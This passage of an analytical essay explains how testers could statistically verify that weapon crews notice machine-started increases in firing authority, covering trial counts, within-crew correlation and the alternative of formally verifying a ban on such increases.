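The directive lists human error and faulty interaction between human and machine as causes of failure. It requires designers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" but does not give a number. If the Pentagon required crews to miss fewer than 1 per cent of machine-started increases in firing authority, it could test them in a simulator. In each trial, a crew would do its normal work until the weapon signalled a change. The crew would pass if it correctly identified the change and could have stopped it before the delay ran out.

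If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials is

*(1 − p)ⁿ.*

If the miss rate is 1 per cent, the chance of no misses in 300 trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. A higher miss rate would make a perfect score even less likely, so if crews do get one, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 per cent. More generally, after *n* trials without a miss, the 95 per cent upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3 divided by *n*.

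A single miss means a longer test. Testers should choose one of these plans before they start, because adding trials after each miss until the design passes would make the result look more certain than it is.

| Misses allowed | Trials needed to support a miss rate below 1 per cent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

Good designs would also often fail under the plan that allows no misses. If the true miss rate is one change in 200, half the permitted rate, a design has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a miss. At one in 1,000, the chance is 74 per cent.

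Independence is the harder condition to meet. Ten crews who each take part in 30 trials provide 300 results, but a crew that misunderstands the signal once is likely to do so again. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by *1 + (m − 1)r*, where *m* is the number of trials per crew and *r* is the correlation between one crew's results. If *r* is 0.1, again an illustrative figure, the divisor is 3.9 and the 300 trials are equivalent to about 77 independent trials. A perfect score would then support only the claim that the miss rate is below about 4 per cent.

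Crews start to expect the signal after the first trial, which makes later trials easier. A realistic test would give each crew one surprise during a long, otherwise ordinary exercise, and would require about 300 crews. Some 60 Patriot batteries took part in the 2003 war. Even with several crews per battery, the test would have needed most of those crews. Testers would probably have to accept a weaker result from fewer crews, or combine a few true surprises with many easier trials and report the two separately.

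Passing the test would not make the weapon safe either. If a force's weapons raised their own authority 1,000 times in a war, a miss rate just under 1 per cent would leave up to ten of those changes unnoticed. Most would be harmless if the weapon had identified its targets correctly, but the unnoticed changes may also be the ones that false tracks triggered.

A ban on machine-started increases is easier to verify because it concerns only the machine, so testers would not need 300 crews. An analyst can write the ban as a single condition: the weapon never goes from semi-automatic to automatic unless an authorised person has selected automatic. A program can then search every state in a model of the weapon's software for violations. Testers would still have to confirm that the model matches the real software, and that no one can select automatic by accident, as someone on the McCain did with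 the steering.
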